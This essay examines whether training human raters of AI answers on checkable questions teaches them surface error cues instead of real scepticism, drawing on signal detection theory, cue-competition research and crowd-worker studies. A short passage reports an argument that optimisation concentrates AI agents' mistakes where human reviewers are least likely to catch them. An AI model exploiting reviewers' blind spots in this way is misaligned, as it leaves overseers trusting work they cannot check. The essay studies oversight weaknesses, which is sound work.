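# When raters learn the surface signs of wrong answers instead of how to doubt confident ones

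## What raters are trained to do, and what they may learn instead

Human raters judge the answers that AI language models write. Developers hire them, usually as contractors, to read a question with one or more answers and record which answer is better or whether an answer is correct. Developers use these verdicts to measure how good a model is and to train it to produce more of what raters approve. Raters make mistakes, especially on harder questions, and an obvious remedy is to train them too. A trainer gives them questions with known answers and tells them after each verdict whether they were right, hoping that the practice will also improve their judgement on questions nobody has the answer to. But raters may instead learn what wrong answers looked like in the practice set, and keep looking for the same signs where wrong answers look different.

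### From a verdict to a trained model

Developers usually use raters' verdicts to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Raters therefore see only a sample of what the language model writes. The reward model scores the rest, and its scores can reflect any habit of the raters that is regular enough to predict.

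*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired and trained about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. The researchers wrote instructions for each task, ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which produced up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they were right, since two raters who believe the same false citation will also agree.

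RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check the answers, as with maths problems that have known results, developers also train models directly on the program's scores. Models also do much of the rating that people used to do. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and that of one from an AI model at less than a cent. But he concludes that the cheaper substitutes have not completely replaced human data, and he cites work in which the best results came from sending the difficult cases to people and most of the others to a model. If this practice spreads, people will spend more of their time on the cases that are hardest to judge.

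### Questions with and without an answer key

A *checkable item* is a question whose answer someone can mark right or wrong, so that a rater can receive feedback. Examples are the boiling point of ethanol and whether a quoted sentence appears in a court judgment. An *open-ended item* is a question for which the rater has no answer key and cannot verify the answer in the time allowed, such as whether a proposed merger will pay off or whether a long argument about vaccine policy holds together. A team of specialists with a month might settle a question that is open-ended for a rater with ten minutes.

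Trainers need an answer key to give feedback, so they can give it only on items whose answers can be checked. Some projects define a key loosely. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of how well language models comment on fiction, evaluators completed a tutorial and then took a qualifying quiz on three stories that experts had annotated, so the key was expert opinion. Passing showed that evaluators could agree with the experts, which has some value, but there was no key for checking the experts' own judgments.

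Raters may learn an *error cue* from feedback, which is a visible feature of an answer that they treat as a sign that it is wrong. For example, someone who has twice caught a model inventing a journal article will start to look up journal articles. *Transfer* is improvement on kinds of items that were not in the training. Practice on arithmetic problems transfers if the rater also gets better at judging business plans. A *false acceptance* means judging a wrong answer to be right. A rater trained on arithmetic may apply every lesson correctly and still approve a fluent business plan that has perfect arithmetic but relies on customers who do not exist.

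### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Psychologists describe such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. The rater's task here is to detect wrong answers. A rater who rejects a wrong answer scores a *hit*, and a rater who rejects a right answer commits a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects; the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the rater rejects. The measure of *discrimination*, the ability to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, is

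d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. A rater who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether that means rejecting a tenth of them or nearly all. In *Can we trust the judge*, an essay that proposes the measure for people who judge debates between AI systems, a hit is the acceptance of a true claim. The two conventions give the same d′, because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

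Each answer can be placed on a scale of suspicion according to how much evidence the rater has that it is wrong. Wrong answers fall higher on the scale on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and d′ measures how far apart they are. The *criterion* is the point on the scale above which the rater rejects an answer. Lowering it increases both hits and false alarms.

In an invented example, a rater rejects 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−1), or 1. After a course on how often models err, the rater rejects 84% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1 − 0, still 1. The rater now accepts 16% of wrong answers instead of 50%, but tells right from wrong no better than before. If four in five of the test answers are wrong, accuracy also rises, from 57% to 77%. Anyone who reports only false acceptances, or only accuracy, could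 therefore mistake a greater tendency to reject answers for a better ability to tell right from wrong.

### What the training might produce

The rater in that example has learned *blanket suspicion*, rejecting more answers of every kind. Their criterion for accepting an answer has become stricter, but their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has not changed.

Practice might instead teach a rater a list of error cues. The list raises d′ on answers that resemble the practice set, because the cues accompany errors there. On open-ended items, the gain remains only if the cues still accompany errors. If right answers carried the cues more often than wrong ones, a rater who relied on the list alone would have a d′ below zero.

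Trainers hope raters will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, including on new kinds of items. Unfortunately, a good score at the end of the course does not show whether a rater has done this or has only learned a list of the surface signs of wrong answers.

A rule to distrust confident answers would add another error cue to the list, like "answers with bad sums are wrong", and it would work poorly wherever right answers also sound confident. Useful scepticism means asking what supports the confidence. A rater can ask whether the cited source says what the answer claims, whether the conclusion would survive if one of the assumptions were false, and how anyone could know the answer. Both confident and hesitant answers may hold up or fail under these questions.

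Searching for support doesn't guarantee that a rater searches critically, either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model. After the participants had the chance to research the answers online, they were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment compared kinds of assistance, not kinds of training, so it doesn't show what a trained rater would have done. But it is a reason not to count time spent looking things up as scepticism.

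Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could converse with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. The researchers suspect that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, though harder questions may also produce longer conversations. People using this strategy can score well on checkable questions without being able to tell when the model is wrong, and the strategy provides less and less oversight as models improve.

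### Why equal suspicion cancels in a comparison

In RLHF the rater usually records which of two answers is better, not whether either is right. Suppose a newly suspicious rater marks both down by the same amount. The answer that was ahead is still ahead, and the verdict is the one the rater would have given before the training. The mathematics of the reward model has the same property. For each pair, Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

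−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. The probability depends only on that difference, so subtracting the same constant from both scores doesn't change it.

An error cue affects a rater's choice when it appears in only one of the two answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often only better than the other, not correct, and that both may be wrong. When both are wrong, a rater with a list of cues will prefer the answer that lacks them, and the language model will learn to write more like it. The rule "distrust confident answers" likewise pushes raters towards the more hesitant answer, whether or not it is right.

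Blanket suspicion matters more when raters judge each answer on its own. The InstructGPT contractors also scored answers from 1 to 7 and flagged invented facts, and some chat services ask users for a thumbs up or down. In these settings, raters who need less evidence to call an answer wrong immediately give more negative ratings, but they are no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

### A hypothesis without a direct test

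Raters may pick up cues from checkable items and carry them over to open-ended ones, but nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. Repeated searches of preprints and the wider web found no experiment that trains raters on checkable items and then measures which cues they use on open-ended ones.

The closest study is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which asked online workers to judge whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The set contained 1,918 sentences, with reference labels from high-quality raters. Workers without AI assistance judged 75.1% correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, after the same pool of workers had had more practice. Practice seems to have helped, although the better workers may also have been more likely to stay. Because both waves used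 the same sentences, we can't tell from the gain whether anything the workers learned would transfer to new ones. Accuracy also depends on both discrimination and the criterion, as the example of the invented rater shows.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats the wider problem as open. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists "systematic human error" first in its research agenda. Limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning can push many verdicts in the same direction, and a model that learns from those verdicts will also learn the error. The institute assumes that answers differ in real quality even when nobody can see the difference immediately, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. Its example is a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run.

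UK AISI notes in its agenda that even non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and it asks whether AI models give off similar signals. If they do, some cues would be worth teaching. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, has invited researchers to apply for funding to work on these problems.

The error is difficult to measure. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about debates in which AI systems argue before a human judge, starts by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. But the fraction depends on the set of questions. A judge who seldom errs on the questions people ordinarily ask may err constantly on the odd ones to which skilled debaters lead. One reader asked how an experiment could establish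 the fraction when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with. One reply was that more time and expertise will supply an answer in some cases.

The same difficulty applies to trained raters, because their error rate on checkable items doesn't establish their error rate on items that can't be checked. Training the model may widen the gap between the two rates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues but does not measure that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A direct test of raters would need questions whose answers the experimenters can check but the raters cannot.

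## How feedback on checkable questions teaches cues: a worked example

This example uses an invented rater and invented figures for her and her colleagues. At the start of her training, her trainer gives her 200 answers to checkable questions, half of them wrong, and tells her after each verdict whether she was correct. Visible slips, such as a column of numbers that does not add up or a citation of an article that does not exist, appear in 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 5 of the 100 right ones.

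The rater can learn about slips from feedback alone. Of the 85 answers that contain one, 80 are wrong, so when she rejects such an answer, she is told she was right 94% of the time. Of the 115 answers without a slip, 95 are right, so accepting them is correct 83% of the time. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people normally find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and fast feedback. This rater soon learns to reject answers that contain a slip and accept the rest.

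By this rule she judges 175 of the 200 answers correctly, or 87.5%. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so her d′, which measures discrimination, is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, a good result.

The score depends on the *cue validity* of slips, which is how much more often they appear in wrong answers than in right ones within a given set of answers. Here it is 80% − 5%, or 75 percentage points. When half the answers in a set are wrong, anyone who judges by a single cue has an accuracy of

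50% + ½ × cue validity

which comes to 50% + 37.5% for the practice set. If the cue validity falls, her accuracy falls with it, even if she spots every slip and never departs from the rule.

### The same rule without an answer key

The rater now moves on to open-ended items, such as whether a proposed merger will pay off. Half the answers are still wrong, but nobody can tell her which half. Suppose that slips appear in 10% of both the wrong answers and the right ones, because the model does arithmetic and cites sources about equally well whether its conclusion is right or wrong. The cue validity of slips is then zero. Her accuracy drops to 50%, which is no better than chance, and she accepts 90% of the wrong answers, up from 20% during the course. She is unlikely to notice the change, because she stopped getting feedback when the course ended.

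Cue validity can also be negative. Better answers may give more figures, dates and sources, which leaves more room for slips, while a vague bad answer may contain none. If slips appear in 5% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, her accuracy is 45%, which is lower than if she ignored slips.

Two colleagues judge open-ended items of the same kind. One, a blanket sceptic, has heard that models are often wrong and rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. The other, a discriminating rater, tests the support for each answer and rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones.

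| Rater and items | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip rule, practice set | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | about 2.5 |
| Slip rule, open-ended items, slips equally common | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Slip rule, open-ended items, slips commoner in right answers | 5% | 15% | 45% | about −0.6 |
| Blanket sceptic, open-ended items | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| Discriminating rater, open-ended items | 60% | 30% | 65% | about 0.78 |

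The sceptic and the discriminating rater both accept 40% of the wrong answers, but the sceptic rejects twice as many right ones. If each had to choose between one right and one wrong answer, the discriminating rater, whose d′ is 0.78, would pick the right one about 71% of the time under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, and the sceptic would pick it half the time.

An accuracy of 65% looks poor next to 87.5%. If the discriminating rater also scored 65% on the practice set, a manager who hired by practice scores would reject the only one of the three raters who can do the job.

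### Seconds for a slip, minutes for an argument

One reason the rater doesn't learn to test arguments as well as look for slips is that testing takes much longer. Suppose that looking for a slip takes her 20 seconds, that testing an argument takes five minutes, and, generously, that the test never fails. Looking for slips in all 200 practice answers takes 67 minutes and catches 80 wrong answers, or 50 seconds per wrong answer caught. Testing the arguments in the 115 answers without a slip would take more than nine and a half hours and catch the other 20, or almost 29 minutes each. If she earns a fixed sum per answer or has a daily quota, the extra testing isn't worth her time.

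On the open-ended items, where slips are equally common in right and wrong answers, 180 of every 200 answers have no slip, and 90 of those are wrong. The same five-minute test of the argument would take ten minutes for each wrong answer it caught. No five-minute test of an open-ended answer could be infallible, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a test of a given quality would catch nearly three times as many wrong answers per hour here as in the practice set, which is the only place the rater gets feedback.

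These times are guesses, but there is evidence that people skip even quick checks. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick gave to students. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer, so the students had to work out the price of the ball. Most people think first of 10 cents, but one addition shows that this is wrong, because the bat alone would then cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein attribute such errors to the effort of checking an intuition, which people sometimes find too difficult and sometimes do not bother to make.

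The students were solving a puzzle, not rating someone else's answer, and nobody had trained them to check. A rater whose job is to find mistakes may be more careful. But the students skipped a check that takes a few seconds, and checking an open-ended item takes much longer and may not give a clear result.

### When one cue crowds out another

Even if the rater reads every argument, she might still learn less about weak arguments than she could from the feedback, because the slips compete with them as cues. Psychologists call this *cue competition*, and it takes two main forms. In *overshadowing*, people or animals learn less about a cue when it always appears with another cue than when it appears alone. In *blocking*, they have already learned that one cue predicts an outcome, so they learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it.

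The best-known explanation is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes how the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome changes on each trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association for one cue, and ΔV is the change in it. The salience α, between 0 and 1, reflects how noticeable the cue is. The learning rate β depends on the outcome, λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. The term in brackets measures surprise, or how far the outcome exceeds what the learner expected from the cues together, so learning stops once the cues fully predict the outcome.

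In this example, the slip has a salience of 0.4 and the weak argument has a salience of 0.1, β and λ are both 1, and every wrong answer contains both cues. On the first wrong answer the rater expects nothing, so the surprise is 1, and the slip gains 0.4 and the weak argument 0.1. Their combined association is now 0.5, so the surprise on the second wrong answer is 0.5, and they gain 0.2 and 0.05. A third wrong answer brings their totals to 0.7 and 0.175. The slip always gains four times as much as the weak argument, so with more wrong answers their totals approach 0.8 and 0.2.

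If the weak argument had appeared without the slip, its strength would have risen to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three wrong answers, passed 0.9 on the 22nd, and continued towards 1. With the slip present, it gains only a fifth of the strength it could have had, even though every wrong answer contained a weak argument.

Blocking limits learning about the weak argument even more. Suppose the trainer starts with five easy examples, all wrong answers in which the only cue is a slip. The slip's strength reaches 0.92, so only 0.08 is left for the two cues to share when slips and weak arguments later appear together. The weak argument gets a fifth of that, or less than 0.02.

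But the original practice set teaches the rater more about weak arguments than either case does, because it contains 20 wrong answers with no slip and 5 right answers with one. Assume that every wrong answer has a weak argument and that no right answer does. If the rater sees answers drawn at random in these proportions, then on average the slip's strength is 0.65 after 20 answers and the weak argument's is 0.34. The two are equal after about 47 answers. After 200, the slip's strength has fallen to 0.11 and the weak argument's has risen to 0.89. The rule predicts that, with enough practice, a perfect cue will overtake an imperfect one that started out stronger, and a trainer can speed this up by choosing examples that separate the two.

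This prediction assumes that she examines the argument in every answer, because a cue she never looks at has no salience for her. If she looks only for slips, their strength settles at about 0.94, and more practice on the same set will not reduce it. Effort and cue competition are separate causes, but a rater who saves effort by skipping the argument also loses the cue that would have corrected the effect of the competition.

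### Cue competition in experiments on people

Experiments have found overshadowing in people, though only under some conditions. In *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues (2022) had people play a version of Space Invaders in which coloured lights warned of an attack that would take away 300 points. Players could avoid the loss by moving to a shelter, but they could not score there. One warning light always appeared alone, and another always appeared with three lights of a different colour. After showing each signal 16 times, the researchers showed the two lights separately and measured how long players sheltered.

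When the attack had followed the lights immediately, players sheltered less in response to the light that had always appeared with another, an effect called overshadowing. When three or nine seconds had separated the lights from the attack, the difference was not significant. Each of these experiments had only 14 players, too few to show that the effect had disappeared, but Herrera and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with different settings. Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023), in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, found it with sounds instead of lights and a gap of five seconds. It is hard to say which of these conditions a rater's situation resembles, because she may have read the slip minutes before the feedback arrives, or the answer may still be on her screen.

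Hurry may make overshadowing worse. In *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, people learned to predict outcomes from combinations of colours and symbols. Exposure time generally made no difference to overshadowing, but when it was very short, people learned mainly about the more salient kind of cue. The researchers had good reason to think this was colour, though they did not control salience directly.

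Whether people are trying to learn also seems to matter. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, asked people to press a key for the colour of a word, a shape, or a word inside a shape. Each word or shape usually appeared in one particular colour, but the instructions did not mention this. People still learned the pattern, responding faster to the usual pairings than to the unusual ones.

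An initial experiment with 139 people tested for overshadowing. People who had seen words and shapes together during training were later 36 milliseconds faster on the usual pairings for words and 37 for shapes. The advantage was 31 milliseconds for people who had seen only words and 42 for those who had seen only shapes. Learning two cues at once therefore did not measurably reduce the speed advantage, although the error rates were less clear.

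A larger experiment tested blocking. (The paper gives a total of 1,510 participants, but its groups add up to 1,240.) People first learned from words alone or shapes alone, and then saw the two together. Without instructions to learn the pattern, they responded to the added cue about as strongly as to the original one, and a statistical comparison moderately favoured no blocking. Other participants read an extra page of instructions telling them to work out which words and shapes went with which colours. Their errors showed blocking, though the evidence from their response times was weak. When asked afterwards which colour each cue had gone with, they were right 68% to 73% of the time for the original cue and 58% to 62% for the added one.

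Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about both cues, but that those who reason about the task discount the added one. Someone who already knows that the word predicts the colour has no good evidence that the shape does too. A rater could sensibly reason the same way. If she hears that an answer with a bad sum is wrong, the sum explains the verdict, and she learns nothing about whether the argument was also at fault.

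A rater in training resembles the instructed participants because she knows she is supposed to learn. She also gets feedback on her performance, as people do in many of the experiments that find blocking, according to *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*. The paper cites work by Beesley and Shanks, who found no blocking when people learned the layout of a visual display without meaning to.

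Blocking is less reliable than textbooks long suggested, even in animals. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on rodents and found blocking in none of them. The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that existing theory could explain this, because it predicts blocking mainly when the two cues reach different senses, such as a light and a tone. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, a response to Soto, acknowledges that ten of the 15 experiments used cues for the same sense. If Soto is right, there is less reason to worry about blocking in raters, because they read slips and weak arguments in the same text. But Schmidt and De Houwer's instructed participants showed blocking with words and shapes, which are both visual.

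Studies of how people learn categories raise a further doubt. If cues compete, extra features should make each one harder to learn. Hoffman and Murphy (2006), in *Category dimensionality and feature knowledge*, compared categories that varied in four features with categories that varied in eight, and found that people learned eight features as easily as four. Hoffman (2008) points out that people know dozens of features of cars, cows and coffee, and doubts that they learned them all by the mechanism that produces blocking. He attributes part of their success to prior knowledge that links the features. A rater who already understands how business plans fail may learn about slips and weak arguments together.

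Even where cues do compete, the loss may be reversible. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) review the human evidence in *Selectivity in associative learning* and argue that competition can arise when people encode a cue, retain it or use it. A reminder might be enough for a rater who has learned that weak arguments go with errors but does not use that knowledge, though it will do little for one who never learned it.

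Cue competition is therefore a plausible cause of narrow learning in raters, but a less certain one than effort. Colours, lights and sounds are also very different from arguments. A rater can see at once whether a light is on, but she has to do some work to see that an argument is weak.

### The case for teaching cues

On one respectable view, the rater with the slip rule has done nothing wrong, because expertise consists of learned cues. Kahneman and Klein both accept a definition from Herbert Simon, a pioneer in the study of human problem-solving: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." By one estimate, chess masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which lets them see a good move without calculating every alternative.

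Teaching cues was the right thing to do in one case from Klein's side of the collaboration. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but they could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers.

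Kahneman's side defends cues differently, arguing that even crude ones can beat expert judgement if someone applies them consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula gives the same score the same weight every time. A later review of 136 studies found that statistical predictions were more accurate than clinical ones in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. A rater who always rejects answers containing slips might likewise outperform a colleague who judges each answer afresh, as long as slips still accompany errors.

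So relying on a cue is not in itself a reason to object to the slip rule. The discriminating rater also relies on cues, such as a source that does not support the claim attached to it, or a forecast that depends on one unexplained assumption. These are better cues for open-ended items if they appear more often in wrong answers to those items than in right ones. That seems likely, because they bear on whether the conclusion follows, but the rater cannot confirm it without an answer key.

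A cue learned in one setting can mislead in another. A few of the neonatal nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on the signs she had learned on adult wards would have been misled, much as the rater is when slips become more common in right answers. The neonatal nurses had learned their cues from infants, and blood tests eventually showed whether they had been correct.

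### Which conditions open-ended rating fails

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions are accurate. When they looked for where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Both hold that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains valid cues and they have an adequate opportunity to learn them, which requires prolonged practice and fast, unequivocal feedback.

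Some open-ended questions probably fail the requirement for valid cues. Kahneman and Klein regard the future price of a single share and the long-term course of politics as practically unpredictable, and cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. No training could make a rater good at judging answers to such questions. A long argument about vaccine policy, by contrast, may contain a contradiction or a misreported trial, and a specialist with enough time could find either. Valid cues exist there, but the rater may not know them or may not have time to find them.

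Open-ended rating almost always fails the requirement for an opportunity to learn. Nobody can tell the rater that she was wrong to approve the merger plan. The facts may settle some cases years later, but she will probably have moved on, and a merger can fail for reasons that were unforeseeable at the time. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that financial analysts and psychotherapists get on their long-term judgements as delayed, sparse and ambiguous. More experience with such feedback makes people more confident but not more accurate.

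The psychologist Robin Hogarth describes this contrast as one between *kind* and *wicked* learning environments. As Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises it, people get accurate and reliable feedback in a kind environment, while in a wicked one the feedback is missing or biased. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who knows a great deal about how weather develops and soon sees whether a forecast was right. One of his examples of a wicked environment is that of an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

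By this standard, the training course is a kind environment because raters get accurate feedback on every verdict. Open-ended rating is wicked because that feedback stops. If managers instead tell raters how often they agree with one another, the environment becomes wicked in the same way as the physician's. Each rater will take her colleagues' agreement as proof that she was right, even if the whole team has learned the slip rule.

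*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a later paper on Hogarth's idea cited in Brooker (2019), *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, separates the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it. This distinction fits the rater's case well. Her feedback was accurate, and her rule was correct for the answers she had seen. But the cue validity of a slip is 75 points in those answers and zero or less in the ones where she later uses the rule. More feedback of the same kind would only make her more certain of the rule.

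She can't rely on her own sense of confidence to warn her. Kahneman and Klein find that people can't tell a sound intuition from an unsound one by how it feels, and that they often feel sure because the information in front of them is consistent, whatever its quality. A tidy answer with no slips is almost always consistent, so it can make her feel sure. Kahneman and Klein also argue that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Neither the professionals nor the people who observe them can easily tell where the skill ends.

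Klein is more hopeful about experts than Kahneman is. In his experience, weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to judge questions outside their competence, and good physicians notice when a case fits no familiar pattern and deliberately search for the diagnosis. He and Kahneman associate this restraint with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A contract rater judging open-ended answers may have written guidelines, but she has no clear feedback and rarely faces consequences for accepting a wrong answer. The answer about the merger also looks familiar, because it appears on the same screen and in the same fluent prose as the practice answers, and its sums are correct.

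## Training crowd workers to recognise machine-written text

In an experiment published in 2021, crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments, practised on three texts, compared with the invented rater's 200 answers. They were learning to recognise machine-written text, which is a different skill from recognising wrong answers. But the researchers knew whether a person or a machine had written each text, so they could give feedback, and they also asked the workers to explain their verdicts. The language models they used are long obsolete and the accuracy figures are out of date, but the explanations are still useful because they show which cues people relied on with and without training.

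### What untrained workers looked for

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed each worker five passages of a little over 100 words each. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. People had written about half of them, and either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3, had written the rest. Workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Each combination of model and type of text had 130 workers, for a total of 780.

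Workers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a passage 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. The workers' confidence hardly changed, with "definitely" chosen about half the time for either model. In the GPT-3 groups, they judged almost two thirds of the passages to be human-written.

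The researchers then sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from workers who had judged GPT-3. The form of the text, such as its spelling or style, accounted for 47.1% of the reasons, and its content, such as whether it made sense, for 24.6%. The other 28.3% were beliefs about what machines can write. One worker thought AI usually "has terrible grammer". Another took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human author, reasoning that a computer would not have left it out. Workers cited spelling and grammar mistakes as evidence of both human and machine authorship, and they agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

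Clark and colleagues conclude that most of these workers underestimated the models. GPT-3 wrote fluently, and its mistakes were more often in the content, where readers have to pay attention to find them. Workers who looked for bad grammar were using a cue that no longer distinguished machine-written text from human writing, and without feedback they had no way to learn this.

Grammar may never have been a good cue, though. The researchers did not analyse comments about GPT-2, and *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that bad grammar was the least reliable reason for calling a sentence machine-written, even when most of the text came from GPT-2. The fall in accuracy shows that GPT-3's text lacked some cues that had helped workers recognise GPT-2, but grammar was probably not the main one. Developers can remove more cues by training models not to make the errors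 raters look for.

### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues next tested whether a few minutes of training would help. They recruited 1,170 new workers, 130 for each combination of training and type of text, and gave each worker passages written by people and by GPT-3.

One group read extra instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another group judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each one. The explanation for one story was that it was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere. The third group saw the same practice passages, each beside a passage that began the same way but came from the other kind of author, human or machine. They picked the machine's passage in each pair, then saw the answer and the explanation.

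Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after practice with feedback and 53% after the paired comparisons. Only practice with feedback produced a significant gain over untrained workers, and only when the researchers combined the results for all three types of text. The gains were 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, and none was significant on its own.

The published figures make it possible to separate discrimination from the criterion, at least roughly. They include the hit rate, here the share of machine texts that workers recognised, and the share of all texts that workers called human. If half the texts were machine-written, the false-alarm rate, or the share of human texts that workers called machine-written, is

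false-alarm rate = 2 × (share of all texts called machine-written) − hit rate

The table applies this formula to the averages for the three types of text.

| Training | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (estimated) | d′ (estimated) | "Definitely" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.0 | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 | 49% |
| Practice with feedback | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.3 | 65% |
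| Paired comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.1 | 53% |

Practice with feedback seems to have made workers slightly better at telling machine texts from human ones. They recognised 14 percentage points more of the machine texts and wrongly flagged only 4 points more of the human texts. The paired comparisons improved recognition of machine texts by about as much, but workers wrongly flagged 10 points more of the human texts, so most of the change came from greater suspicion of all texts.

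Workers' reasons changed much more than their accuracy. After practice with feedback, form accounted for 32.5% of the reasons instead of 47.1%, and content for 50.0% instead of 24.6%. Three examples were apparently enough to change which features workers mentioned, but the workers may have been repeating terms from the three explanations they had just read. Even if they were looking for new cues, this would help only if the cues were valid and the workers read closely enough to notice them.

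The share of "definitely" verdicts rose by about 15 percentage points, three times the rise in accuracy. Anyone who judged the training by the workers' comments and confidence would have thought it was very successful.

The instructions changed workers' verdicts the least, although they explicitly named the misleading cues. Clark and colleagues note that the instructions were also the easiest training to ignore. Telling raters to disregard spelling may therefore do little unless they also see examples where spelling misleads them.

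### Longer practice

Three examples are very little practice, and people have improved more in longer studies. Dugan and colleagues turned the task into a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time. Each passage began with a human-written sentence and usually switched to machine-written text later, and players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for the exact sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early. After each round, they saw which sentences were machine-written. The 241 players, all students on an artificial intelligence course, found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

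One class received the same course credit whatever their scores, and they did not improve: the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06. The other class earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide to spotting machine-written text. They did improve, with a correlation of 0.42. Both classes got feedback, so feedback alone was not enough. It is hard to tell whether the incentive or the guide made the difference, especially as students in the second class also played about three times as many rounds each. Among the answers to a survey after the game, having read the guide best predicted a player's score, though keener students may also have been more likely to read it.

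Some players instead learned to earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence, since only late guesses could score. This strategy would be useless outside the game. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 of the 241 players.

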